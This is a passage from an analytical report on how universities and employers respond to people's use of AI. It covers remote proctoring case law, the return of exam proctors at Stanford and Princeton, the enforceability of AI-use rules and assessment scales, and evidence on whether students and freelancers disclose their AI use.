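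Remote exams also help some of the people whom room scans burden. Ogletree took the chemistry test at home during the Covid-19 pandemic because, according to the complaint, health problems made it impossible to attend in person. A university that drops remote proctoring owes such students another way to sit the exam, such as a testing centre near their home or an oral exam by video call. The claim of unequal harm is therefore a reason to choose the form of observation carefully. It is strongest against automated flags, because their error rates for different groups may be unknown.

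### Does remote proctoring catch cheats?

At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues had 30 students sit an exam under the proctoring program Proctorio and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a human who checked the recordings identified only one (*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, 2021). With so few cheaters in the study, the true detection rate is uncertain, but this result would be unlikely if the software caught most cheaters.

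Judge Calabrese found the evidence for room scans similarly weak. Ogletree pointed out that a student could leave notes or a phone in another room and fetch them during the test, because the university did not require students to stay on camera throughout. The university argued that scans deter cheating but offered little evidence that they do.

The best reply to the sceptics is nonetheless that proctoring could deter cheating even if it catches no one. The Twente experiment could not measure this because the students who cheated did so on the researchers' instructions. Dartmouth's *Exams and Proctoring*, a guide for instructors, cites surveys and field experiments that found more cheating in unproctored settings. These findings undermine any claim that observation is useless, but they don't show how well a webcam deters students who have learnt what it misses and can easily use a chatbot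 on a second device just outside the picture.

Workplace monitoring software has the same gap, because it covers the company laptop but not the employee's own phone. The employer collects a lot of information about everyone and still cannot rule out that AI was used in a given report.

Together, the four claims make a good case against remote proctoring and continuous logging, but none is a good argument against having a proctor in an exam hall.

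### What the law allows

The best-known American ruling on remote proctoring no longer has any legal force. Ogletree sued under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government and so applies to public universities but not to private ones. Cleveland State replied that a room scan was not a search at all. It relied on a 1971 Supreme Court decision that let a state make welfare payments conditional on a caseworker's home visit. Judge Calabrese disagreed, partly because the university applied its scans unevenly and with uncertain consequences for anyone who refused. He then weighed four factors:

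- **The privacy interest.** The home has the strongest protection, and Ogletree was an adult, unlike the schoolchildren in earlier cases about drug testing.
- **The intrusion.** The scan was brief and the student controlled the camera. But other students could see it, and the university gave about two hours' notice after the professor had removed a clause on such checks from the syllabus.
- **The government's concern.** Protecting the integrity of exams is a legitimate aim, and this factor favoured the university.
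- **Effectiveness.** Sporadic use at the discretion of staff did not show that scans protect exams in a way that other methods cannot.

He ruled for Ogletree in August 2022, and an amended opinion that December limited the remedy to Ogletree. The University of Vermont's *Room Scanning During Remote Testing Ruled Unconstitutional* nevertheless told the university's instructors to stop scanning rooms. On 4 December 2023, the federal appeals court for the region vacated the judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the complaint, according to *Room Scans FAQs* by the proctoring company Honorlock. Benne notes that the reasons were procedural. The appeals court did not endorse room scans, so the constitutional question remains open.

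The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers software that claims to detect from a student's face that she is nervous but, according to guidelines the European Commission issued that month, not software that only tracks where she is looking.

The Act permits other AI systems that detect forbidden behaviour during tests or monitor employees' performance and behaviour, but classes them as high-risk. Their providers and users must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The new date for testing and workplace systems is 2 December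 2027. The ban on emotion recognition already applies.

Rulings on remote proctoring under data-protection law have been mixed. In 2020 a court in Amsterdam let the University of Amsterdam use the proctoring program Proctorio despite a challenge from student bodies, and an appeal court agreed in 2021. Also in 2021, Italy's data-protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its use of Respondus, another proctoring program. It held, among other things, that the university lacked a valid legal basis for processing students' biometric data. The two cases suggest that European universities may proctor remotely under some conditions, but that students' consent is a weak legal basis for doing so.

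Employees in some countries have a collective say in how they are monitored, which students mostly lack. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, a works council elected by employees must agree before an employer introduces technology to monitor their behaviour or performance. Dutch works councils have a similar right of consent. A German employer who wants to log chatbot use on office computers must therefore negotiate the terms first. The council's consent satisfies the condition of agreement, but a log that runs all day is still surveillance.

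### Stanford and Princeton bring back proctors

Two American universities that had barred even invigilators from exams changed their rules in 2026. Stanford's 1921 code asked students to hold each other to account, and in return instructors did not proctor exams. The students' side of this arrangement worked poorly. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026), the university recorded 136 honour-code violations in 2018–19, of which students reported two, and 393 in 2020–21, of which students reported none.

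In April 2023 the Undergraduate Senate twice declined to approve a reform package that included a study of proctoring. According to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate moves to allow exam proctoring*, the faculty voted the next day to permit proctoring unless every governing body accepted the original package. The package won final approval that June, and a pilot began in spring 2024.

Opinion had shifted by the end of the pilot. The undergraduate and graduate student bodies voted for proctoring, and the Faculty Senate approved it unanimously on 23 April 2026. Stanford's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) reports that instructors in the pilot thought it helped them assess learning and reduced students' frustration. These were impressions, and the university did not present them as a measured fall in cheating. The pilot's co-chair, Jennifer Schwartz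 Poehlmann, said the old system put an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers.

Since 1 September 2026, Stanford has allowed but not required instructors to proctor in-person assessments. The new guidance forbids phones and smart glasses unless the instructor allows them. It does not cover remote proctoring, which the university excluded from the study from the start and now strongly discourages because of doubts about whether it can uphold the honour code fairly. Stanford is still testing lockdown browsers for use in proctored rooms. One student in a politics course had to write an essay exam by hand after the browser malfunctioned.

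Princeton went further and made proctoring compulsory for in-class exams. Jarrett and Gordin (2026) point out in *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* that the honour code of 1893 never mentioned supervision and that the faculty had imposed the proctoring ban on itself. The ban already had an exception for students who sat an exam apart from their classmates. The system had weakened because students using AI on small devices are hard for others to notice, and because fear of exposure on social media had led many students to report anonymously, which made the reports difficult to investigate.

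Under the new rule, which took effect on 1 July 2026, the proctor is a witness who does not interfere with the exam. If the proctor suspects a violation, the student-run Honor Committee hears the evidence under its existing procedures. The faculty passed the change with one opposing vote, but students were more divided. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports a survey of 806 students in which 50.1% favoured proctoring and 44.9% opposed it.

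Meanwhile, accusations are rising, according to The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026). The next report will be hard to compare with this one, since an extra witness in the room could both deter cheating and expose more of it.

The change has drawbacks. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who served on the working group, told The Stanford Daily it was "very unfortunate" that grades would probably have to depend far more on timed tests and less on homework. In *Making evidence of learning visible at Monash*, Fawns, Seligmann and Palermo (2025) regard invigilated exams as a narrow form of assessment that raises questions of equity. They suggest using class time instead, for example in a history "studio" where tutors move between groups of students and discuss their reasoning as they work. The tutors are still observing students, but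 they can do so as briefly and openly as in an exam.

### A strict and a moderate reading

An institution that says it will not put people under surveillance could mean, on a strict reading, that it will not observe how people work at all. On a moderate reading, it could mean that it will allow only observation that is brief, open and agreed in advance.

| Response | Strict reading | Moderate reading |
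|---|---|---|
| Rules | Available, without checks | Available, with checks only during supervised work |
| Disclosure | Available | Available |
| Redesigned tasks | Available, except for parts that staff observe | Available |
| Process evidence | Only what people volunteer | Volunteered material, plus work that teachers see in class |
| Supervised assessment | Excluded | Available |
| Answerability | Available | Available |
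| Watermarks and provenance records | Available where they do not log a person's work | Available where they do not log a person's work |

The strict reading is simple, and it may suit an employer who only needs a sound report, but it is nearly unworkable for a body that certifies ability. Under it, a nursing school could not watch a student give an injection, and a language department could not hear a student speak. Even the old honour codes did not meet it, since they relied on students to watch each other.

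From here on, this report uses "surveillance" in the moderate sense. Institutions that rule out surveillance can therefore still use exam halls, oral exams, observed practicals, and, in a supervised room, a lockdown browser that only blocks other programs. They cannot use remote proctoring, compulsory logging of keystrokes or drafts, or software that tracks employees through the day.

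## Rules that cannot be enforced

A rule is the easiest response for an institution that can neither detect AI use nor watch for it. The lecturer who sets the essay on the First World War can add one sentence to the instructions, saying that students may plan the essay with a chatbot but must write it themselves. Students who want to comply will then know when to stop using the chatbot, but the rule won't prevent a student from handing in a chatbot's essay unread.

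Ansari coded 55 university policy documents, in a sample weighted towards the United Kingdom, and found that 31 define named categories of AI use. Twenty-four permit AI within limits by default, and four prohibit it. Limited permission is harder to enforce than a complete ban, because a student whose prose sounds AI-generated can attribute it to the planning or editing that the rule allows.

### Telling people and changing the task

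*Talk is cheap*, a 2025 article on university assessment by Corbin, Dawson and Liu, distinguishes two ways of responding to AI. A discursive change gives students instructions but leaves the task as it was, so it works only if they know the rule, understand it and choose to follow it. A structural change alters the format or mechanics of the task, so it works whether or not students obey. Forbidding AI in a take-home essay is discursive, while moving the writing into a supervised classroom is structural. Asking students to declare their AI use is also discursive, because they can choose not to declare it.

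Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, sets out the article's three objections to discursive changes. Such changes assume that students understand the categories, that they will comply despite strong incentives not to, and that somebody can check whether they have.

Rules on AI use can be hard for students to understand. A category that has to cover law, chemistry and dance must be abstract, so a student has to decide whether "editing" includes letting a program rewrite a clumsy paragraph. The English ombudsman's case of the student who believed the rules allowed Grammarly began with this sort of doubt. According to Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World*, students have described building their own ethical frameworks for AI. Their teachers do not always help. Most of the 733 undergraduates in a survey by Stone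 (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, said that their professors talked about AI but did not integrate it into their courses.

Corbin and colleagues conclude that changing the rules students are given, without changing the tasks, probably does more harm than good to the validity of assessments. They describe an "enforcement illusion", in which a university publishes a scheme and comes to believe its assessments are secure. Writing and explaining the scheme also takes time that staff could use to redesign the tasks.

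### Traffic lights and the AI Assessment Scale

The criticised schemes include traffic lights, which sort assignments by colour. Furze (2024) explains in *AIAS* that red means students should not use AI, green means they may use it freely, and amber means something like "use with caution". Amber is the least useful to a student deciding whether to use AI to finish a draft.

The AI Assessment Scale is a more detailed scheme with five levels. It grew out of a March 2023 blog post by Leon Furze, an Australian educator, and schools and universities around the world soon adopted it. *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024) describes the original and a substantial revision. The current wording appears in *The AI Assessment Scale* (Perkins, Furze and colleagues, 2024).

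| Level | Original scale | Current scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI at any point | No AI, in a controlled environment |
| 2 | AI for ideas and structure, with no AI content in the final submission | AI for planning and initial research, with the student developing and refining the ideas |
| 3 | AI for editing the student's own work, with the unedited original in an appendix | AI for drafting, feedback and refinement, with the student evaluating and changing its output |
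| 4 | AI for specified parts of the task, with the student citing and discussing its output | AI for any part of the task, under the student's direction |
| 5 | AI throughout, with no need to say which parts it produced | Creative uses of AI that students and teachers may design together |

Several of the original limits were impossible to check. A student at level 3 could have a chatbot write a polished essay and then a rougher "original" for the appendix. Perkins and colleagues dropped the appendix for this reason. They also dropped the traffic-light colours, partly because red and green implied that some kinds of assessment were better than others. They made the limit firmer only at level 1, by specifying a supervised setting without access to digital technology, apart from assistive tools for students who need them.

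Furze (2025) argues in *How I use the AI Assessment Scale* that permitting any AI use, from level 2 of the scale upwards, amounts to permitting all of it. In a 2025 commentary quoted in Bellamy's *Bridging the Two-Lane approach and the AI Assessment Scale*, Perkins, Roe and Furze write that it is "neither possible nor fair" to label a task with a level and expect students to comply. They present the scale as a tool for designing assessments, and the levels from 2 upwards are not meant to keep students honest. A teacher who chooses level 2 for a film course, for example, might grade the storyboard, because she can judge how a student planned a shot sequence whether or not AI helped.

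This answers much of the criticism in *Talk is cheap*, but only for teachers who do the redesign. A school that prints the five levels on its old assignments has made a discursive change, because the instructions are new but the tasks are the same. *How (not) to use the AIAS* (Furze, 2025) lists using the scale for security as the first common mistake. Furze writes that many students will follow the stated level but a sizeable number won't. His *Beyond Scales* (2026) describes every framework for AI in education, including his own, as useful for a time and then insufficient.

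Perkins and colleagues cite an early pilot as evidence that the scale can reduce misconduct. That result is hard to interpret because a university that permits more uses of AI will record fewer breaches even if students behave as before.

### When a rule deters

Whether a rule can hold without goodwill is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a person cares only about their own advantage. Let *g* be what they gain by breaking the rule, *F* the penalty if the institution proves the breach, and *p* the chance that it does. The rule holds for this person only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

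p × F ≥ g

If AI adds 5 marks to an essay and the penalty is 50 marks, the chance of proof must reach 10%, because 10% of 50 is 5. At a 4% chance the expected penalty is only 2 marks, and breaking the rule pays. (If the university also takes back the 5 marks, the required chance falls slightly, to 5/55, or about 9%.)

The chance of proof may be lower than 10%, because a marker has to suspect the essay before a panel can find the case proved. If markers suspect one in five of the students who break the rule, and panels find against a quarter of those, the chance is 5%. The penalty would then have to be 100 marks, the whole essay. At a 1% chance it would have to be 500 marks, so the university would have to threaten the student's degree. Panels may well want stronger evidence before they impose such a severe penalty, which would lower the chance of proof further.

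False accusations weaken the deterrent further. An honest student also runs some risk, *q*, of a wrong finding, so obeying the rule does not remove the danger of punishment. What deters is the difference between the two risks, and the condition becomes:

(p − q) × F ≥ g

With a penalty of 50 marks and a 2% chance that an honest student loses a case, the chance of proving a real breach must reach 12% to give students a reason to obey. If a panel judged by prose style alone and was as likely to punish honest students as dishonest ones, no penalty would give them that reason.

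Students who use AI gain time as well as marks. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kapoor that a student can spend under 30 minutes generating something to submit in place of a night's work. For a student with a job or three deadlines in one week, the time saved may matter more than the grade. Better models increase both the marks and the time a student can gain, but they don't help the university prove its case.

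An employer's ban on chatbots is also hard to enforce. An analyst who can save two hours on every report by using a chatbot on her own phone has a lot to gain and almost no chance of being found out. The ban may only make her hide what she does. Furze describes pockets of secret expertise in schools and universities, and says the institution's own rules sometimes push it underground. An employee who is hiding her chatbot use cannot easily ask a manager which client files are safe to paste in.

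### What an unenforced ban does to marks

Suppose a department awards ten scholarships to the students with the highest essay marks and forbids AI. One student writes her essay unaided and earns 68, which would place her tenth if everyone followed the rule. Twelve classmates whose own work would have earned between 64 and 67 use AI, gain 5 marks each and finish between 69 and 72. She drops to 22nd and gets no scholarship, although her essay has not changed.

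A student who obeys her department's ban on AI would have come tenth and won a scholarship if nobody had used AI. She would also have come tenth if the department had allowed AI and everybody had gained 5 marks. She loses the scholarship only because she obeys the ban and others do not, and each additional classmate who breaks it gives her a stronger reason to break it too.

Allowing AI would not fully restore the ranking of students, because some gain more from it than others. Kapoor reports that low-income, female and racially underrepresented students use AI less, and students with money can pay for better models. A department that lifts its ban therefore replaces some unfairness to honest students with some unfairness to students with poorer access. It can reduce the unfairness of unequal access by giving every student the same tool, but it has no comparable remedy for the unfairness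 a ban causes to honest students.

The ban also misleads people who read the marks. A graduate school that knows a department permits AI will treat a 72 for coursework with some caution. If the department's handbook forbids AI, the same 72 looks like proof of unaided ability, although the students may have worked in the same way. Chirikov has found signs of this problem in grades, and told Kapoor that AI use on assignments may inflate a whole course's grades relative to what its students know. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* reports a similar pattern across subjects.

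### Why many people obey anyway

Few people are as calculating as the student in the deterrence condition. Most feel some discomfort at breaking a rule they think is reasonable, and that discomfort counts as a cost. If *c* is the cost, in the person's own eyes, of breaking the rule, then leaving false accusations aside the condition becomes:

p × F + c ≥ g

A student who would feel as bad about cheating as about losing 6 marks will not cheat to gain 5, even if nobody could ever catch her. A rule without enforcement can therefore work, as long as it makes people care about keeping it.

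Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, defends rules and thinks *Talk is cheap* overstates its case. He argues that if most students want to learn and follow the rules, they benefit from knowing what the rules are. He adds that talking openly about AI lets shared standards develop, and that clear expectations let institutions handle misconduct in a more targeted way. He agrees that assessments need structural change, but expects it to take a long time in underfunded universities and fears that trust in degrees could collapse first.

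The objection that rules take up time applies most strongly to elaborate schemes that require staff to classify every assignment. Staff need very little time to write a paragraph that explains what a task is for and what kinds of help would defeat its purpose.

Some evidence suggests that students respond to rules. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at a selective American college and found that they intended to use AI less under more restrictive policies, but that gaps in their knowledge of the rules may limit the effect. The survey recorded stated intentions, and students may find the rules harder to follow in the week of a deadline than they expect.

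In 1993 the American researchers Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño published a survey of more than 6,000 students at 31 colleges, in which students at colleges with honour codes admitted to less cheating. Colleges with codes may attract different students, and the survey long predates chatbots. But McCabe and Treviño also found that a student's cheating was closely linked to how much they thought their peers cheated, which helps to explain how a code can fail. Once students believe that many classmates are cheating, they lose less by joining in and more by abstaining. Princeton's students seem to have reached that stage before proctors returned. A code also does little to help prove cheating if students rarely report one another, as at Stanford.

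The largest study of how undergraduates use AI, led by Chirikov and published in *Science* in May 2026, covers more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. About two-thirds had used generative AI. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 37% used it at least monthly and 9% said they had used it to cheat. According to Kapoor, the 9% is a share of the students who used AI, which would make it about 6% of all students.

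If students cared only about marks and time, a much larger share should have cheated, since the chance of proof was low. That suggests that norms were doing some of the work, but there are other explanations:

- **Familiarity.** A third of the students had not used AI at all.
- **Weaker models.** The students answered in spring 2024, when AI had less to offer them, and Chirikov says that the survey already feels as if it came from "a past life".
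- **Unclear rules.** The researchers used an indirect method of questioning that made it easier to admit to cheating, but students still had to recognise that their AI use was forbidden. Chirikov calls the figures conservative.

Daily users of AI were also much more likely than monthly users to report cheating with it (26% against 7%). Frequent use may make students less reluctant to cheat, or students who are inclined to cheat may use AI more, and Chirikov says the data cannot show which. If the first explanation is right, the cheating rate has probably risen a good deal since 2024, because daily use has become more common. British undergraduates' growing use of unedited AI text in assessed work also suggests that cheating has risen, though some of their courses may have allowed it.

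### The case for a middle lane

Some universities have responded by sorting assessments into two lanes, supervised tests and open tasks. Curtis (2025), in *The two-lane road to hell is paved with good intentions*, argues that this would impoverish education. He wants a middle lane in which students may use AI within limits.

Curtis's main argument is an analogy with contract cheating, in which a student pays somebody else to do the work. Universities often fail to detect it, yet nobody proposes allowing ghostwriters in some assessments for that reason. He argues that the difficulty of detecting AI use is likewise no reason to allow unlimited AI.

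A university can enforce a middle lane with several weak checks instead of one decisive one. A marker can verify references, ask the student a few questions about the essay and compare it with something the student wrote in class. Suppose each check exposes one in five students who break the rule and wrongly implicates one in fifty honest ones. If the university acts only when at least two of the three checks agree, and the checks err independently, it will catch about 10.4% of those who break the rule and wrongly accuse about 0.1% of the others. A 10.4% chance of being caught is just enough to deter a student who would gain 5 marks by breaking the rule and lose 50 if caught.

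In practice the checks are unlikely to be independent. A student who had a chatbot write the essay and then studied it carefully will have sound references and answer the questions well, so passing one check makes passing the next more likely. Careless students are the easiest to catch this way, and the university may still be unable to prove which kind of help a student received.

HERDSA's *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’* describes a working approach for essays. The teacher permits limited AI use, relies partly on in-person assessments to confirm what students have learnt, and tries to build trust with students. That trust is easier to build in a seminar than in a lecture course with 300 students.

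Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman, who developed the two-lane approach at the University of Sydney, reply that there is no "viable middle ground", because a university cannot control AI use in unsupervised tasks. The University of Sydney therefore tells its staff that honour codes, written bans and detection software are not enough to secure an assessment.

One weakness in the analogy with ghostwriting is that AI is much easier to misuse. A ghostwriter costs money, takes time and knows what the student did, and hardly anybody hires one by accident. AI is often free and built into the programs students write with, so a student who opens a grammar tool is, as Chirikov puts it, "just one click away" from having it rewrite the whole piece. A ban on ghostwriting draws a clear line that most students never approach, but a limit on AI requires them to stop partway through something they do every day.

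The analogy with ghostwriting shows that a university may sensibly forbid what it cannot reliably detect. But the ban never proved that a particular student wrote a particular essay, and take-home essays were weak evidence of authorship long before ChatGPT. A university can keep a middle lane to help students learn, telling them that they will understand the war's causes better if they draft the argument themselves, without certifying anything on the assumption that they complied. The disagreement matters most when the middle-lane mark counts heavily towards a degree. In that case the two-lane side has the better argument, because the mark has to be credible to people who have no reason to trust the student.

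Labels alone do not solve the problem for the two-lane approach either. Corbin, Liu and colleagues warn that calling a task "open" without changing how it works preserves the enforcement illusion. An open essay with a traditional marking scheme may still reward the student who bought the best model.

### Taking away the gain

A university that cannot make violations easier to prove, and does not want to raise the penalty, can reduce what students gain by breaking the rule. For example, in 2026 the Berkeley mathematician Richard Borcherds stopped grading homework for correctness and began giving credit for handing it in on time. According to Greenwood, he told the *California Post* that grading for correctness gives students a huge incentive to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty".

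Under the old system, a student who struggled with a problem and got it wrong received a lower mark than a classmate who copied a chatbot's correct answer. Now both receive the same credit, and the honest student can show her mistakes without losing marks. No one has to investigate who used AI, because finding out would not change anyone's mark.

Under completion credit, a student can still have a chatbot do the homework in a few minutes and get the same credit as one who spent the evening on it. She loses the practice, and whether that matters to her depends on the rest of the course. If most of the grade comes from a supervised exam, the time saved isn't worth the lost practice, as the Turkish students found when their AI-assisted practice left them worse off in the exam. If no such exam follows, the credit shows little more than that she handed the work in on time. Borcherds himself calls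 completion credit "not a very good system" but says that he does not have a better one.

Lecturers who are unwilling to go that far can make unsupervised work count for less. A 5-mark gain on an essay adds 2.5 marks to the final result if the essay is worth half of the course grade, but only half a mark if it is worth a tenth. The honest student's disadvantage and her reward for writing an excellent essay both shrink in the same proportion, and some students will put in less effort when less depends on the essay.

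## Asking people to disclose AI use

A lecturer who lets students use AI for an essay may still want to know what each of them used it for, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. Disclosure is the main response in 17 of the 55 university policy documents that Ansari coded, more than any other single approach, although another 20 combine several. The documents differ much more on what a declaration should contain.

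### Four forms of disclosure

| Form | Example from the history essay | What the lecturer learns if it is true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | "I used generative AI for this essay" | The student did not work entirely without AI | What the AI did |
| List of tools and purposes | "ChatGPT for an outline, Grammarly for spelling" | Which qualities of the essay are weak evidence of the student's own ability | How much of the help ended up in the essay |
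| Appendix of prompts and outputs | The student's questions to the chatbot and its replies | Who supplied the main ideas and how critically the student treated them | Any conversation the student did not include |
| Answer given only when asked | "Yes, a chatbot suggested the second argument" | Whatever the lecturer thought to ask about | Everything else, and every essay nobody asks about |

Some universities require only the general statement. Hong Kong Metropolitan University and ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, want a list of each tool and its purpose, and the University of Toronto is among those that ask for an appendix. Some courses at Carnegie Mellon require a student's full prompt history, according to Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray?*, an article based on interviews with academics. Requiring the full history comes close to surveillance because it exposes how the student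 worked from start to finish.

Because 94% of British undergraduates use AI for assessed work, a lecturer learns almost nothing from a student's truthful statement that she used it. A list of what she used it for is much more useful. If she declares that a chatbot suggested her outline, the lecturer knows that the essay's clear structure is poor evidence of her planning, and can concentrate on the argument.

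*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) recommends that researchers declare AI use for each stage of their work, and Ansari's article shows how this helps a reader. He says that a language model extracted data from his sources and proposed a code for each one, and that he reviewed every code. He also says that AI helped with early versions of his research questions and several of his future scenarios. A reader who doubts one of his counts therefore knows where an error could have come in.

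### How many people comply

The best-known figure comes from King's Business School in London, where students had to complete a declaration of AI use on their coursework coversheet. According to Ansari, Chahna Gonsalves, a senior lecturer there, found that 74% of students left the declaration incomplete. Kohli reports the figure as 74% of the students who had used AI.

These versions imply very different rates of nondisclosure. At about that time, 53% of British undergraduates used AI for assessed work. Suppose that 74 students in 100 left the form blank, 47 of them because they had nothing to declare. Then 27 of the 53 AI users did not disclose their use, or about half, compared with three-quarters in Kohli's version.

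Students leave disclosure forms blank for different reasons. Loughborough University says they may misunderstand the rules, forget the requirement or deliberately hide something. An article in Times Higher Education attributes nondisclosure to ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and fear of academic repercussions. Marc Watkins of the Mississippi AI Institute for Teachers told Kohli that low compliance could point to "a communication gap or deeper issues of trust or clarity".

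The other figure Ansari cites is much weaker. *Governança de Inteligência Artificial Generativa nas Universidades*, by Maranhão, Pela and colleagues, reports on a questionnaire they emailed to students at the University of São Paulo's law faculty in late 2023. Ninety-four students replied, and 71.4% said they did not indicate AI use in their work. That percentage cannot be a share of all 94, since 67 students would be 71.3% and 68 would be 72.3%. Several other figures in the report fit a group of 23, so the result may rest on a couple of dozen people. The researchers also warn that students who like technology may have been more likely to reply. None of the students who had declared their AI use reported a reprimand.

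There is little newer evidence on declarations. No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers, mentions recent surveys, without naming them, in which the share of students declaring AI use has fallen from over 90% to 32% at some institutions since the previous academic year. AI use has not fallen, so if the surveys are right, students have become more reluctant to declare it.

*Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities. Of those who use AI for their degree, 67% said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. But people under-report cheating in surveys. *AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit* (The Cheat Sheet) describes a 2023 study of nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam, in which Nguyen and Goto estimated that students used AI to cheat almost three times as often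 as they admitted.

### Freelancers who wait for the question

At work, the most common practice is to disclose AI use only if a client or manager asks, which may never happen. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers who find jobs through online platforms. Sixteen disclosed AI use only if a client asked. Nine disclosed it with a reassurance, for example that AI had only helped with proofreading, and eight decided case by case. Five always told the client at the outset, and three never disclosed it.

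Most freelancers who did not disclose their AI use thought it was too ordinary to mention, rather than fearing the client's reaction. One compared disclosing it to telling your boss which software you use to send emails. Many also assumed the client already knew. In a follow-up survey, nearly two-thirds of freelancers believed clients could spot AI use most of the time from the work alone, but clients rated their own confidence in doing so at only 3.1 out of 5. A freelancer may therefore take a client's silence as consent when the client has not noticed the AI use.

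About a quarter of clients (25.9%) expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Written policies did not remove this mismatch. When a policy encouraged AI, about half of freelancers thought they had to declare it, although most clients did not need them to. Clients most wanted disclosure when a policy banned AI, and they expected to be told of any breach, but freelancers were least likely to disclose then, often because they thought an admission would only prove misconduct.

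### What a lecturer can infer from silence

Suppose that 940 of 1,000 students used AI for an essay, in line with the HEPI survey, and that 26% of those users declare it. The 26% is Gonsalves's figure as Kohli reports it. It comes from one business school in the early days of ChatGPT, so applying it to students today is an assumption. Then 244 students declare their AI use and 756 say nothing. Of those 756, 696 (92%) used AI and 60 did not.

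Before reading the forms, the lecturer could have assumed that each student had a 94% chance of having used AI. If a student doesn't declare AI use, that chance falls to 92%, too small a drop to be useful. The table shows how the 92% figure changes if more users declare, assuming that no student declares AI use falsely.

| Share of users who declare | Users who declare | Users who stay silent | Non-users | Share of silent students who used AI |
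|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 244 | 696 | 60 | 92% |
| 50% | 470 | 470 | 60 | 89% |
| 80% | 752 | 188 | 60 | 76% |
| 95% | 893 | 47 | 60 | 44% |

If a student doesn't declare AI use, we can infer that they probably didn't use it only when at least about 94% of users declare their use. Even an unusually honest class could fall short of that.

A narrower question helps in a different way. Suppose the lecturer asks only whether the essay contains text that a chatbot wrote. If 250 of the 1,000 essays do, and 26% of those students say so, she receives 65 declarations. Among the 935 silent students, 185 (20%) have AI text in their essays, compared with 25% of the whole class. Silence still changes her estimate very little, but she now learns something from each of the 65 declarations that she could not have assumed.

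### What honesty costs

People who disclose AI use are often trusted less than those who do not. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides the main evidence, from thirteen experiments comparing trust in the two groups. The tasks ranged from communication and data analysis to art, and the AI users included professors, supervisors, job applicants and investment funds. The more than 5,000 participants included students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors.

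*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust fell even when the person said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked the result. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate to them.

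The penalty for disclosing AI use appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a university cannot count on a requirement to remove the stigma. But the experiments compared people who disclosed with people who did not. They do not show how large the penalty would be if everyone in a class disclosed, leaving the marker no undisclosed work to prefer.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. In their summary for general readers, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they infer that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy. That depends on how likely exposure is, just as the force of a rule depends on how likely it is that a violation can be proved.

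If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a person who cares only about reputation will disclose only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If it reduces trust ten times as much, the chance must be above 10%. When such a person asks a chatbot for ideas but writes every sentence alone, there is almost no risk of exposure, so disclosing would hurt their reputation more than staying silent. Schilke and Reimann suggest that an employer could make a compulsory policy work by enforcing it strictly with tools such as AI detectors, but an institution that cannot detect most AI use cannot do this.

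*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports a similar penalty among colleagues in four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way. A 2024 conference poster on the first three experiments, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, also describes a hiring task in which participants had a stake in choosing well. Those who did not use AI were less likely to hire AI users.

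Students face the same problem with markers. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* describes research by Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson in which lecturers lowered marks for AI use. One lecturer asked whether a student who could produce equally good work without AI wasn't more capable. The lecturers changed their minds when the researchers pointed out that the rules allowed declared AI use.

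The lecturer's question was reasonable. If the mark is supposed to show what a student can do alone, a declaration that a chatbot supplied the argument is relevant evidence, and a marker who ignores it gives a misleading result. But this is also when a student has the strongest reason to hide AI use. If a department takes 3 marks off for declared AI use, the 244 students in the example who declare it lose marks, and the 696 who stay silent lose nothing.

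### Where the cost shrinks

Several studies suggest that the penalty depends on who is judging. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), engineers at a technology company reviewed identical code. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the gap was larger for women and older workers. But the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

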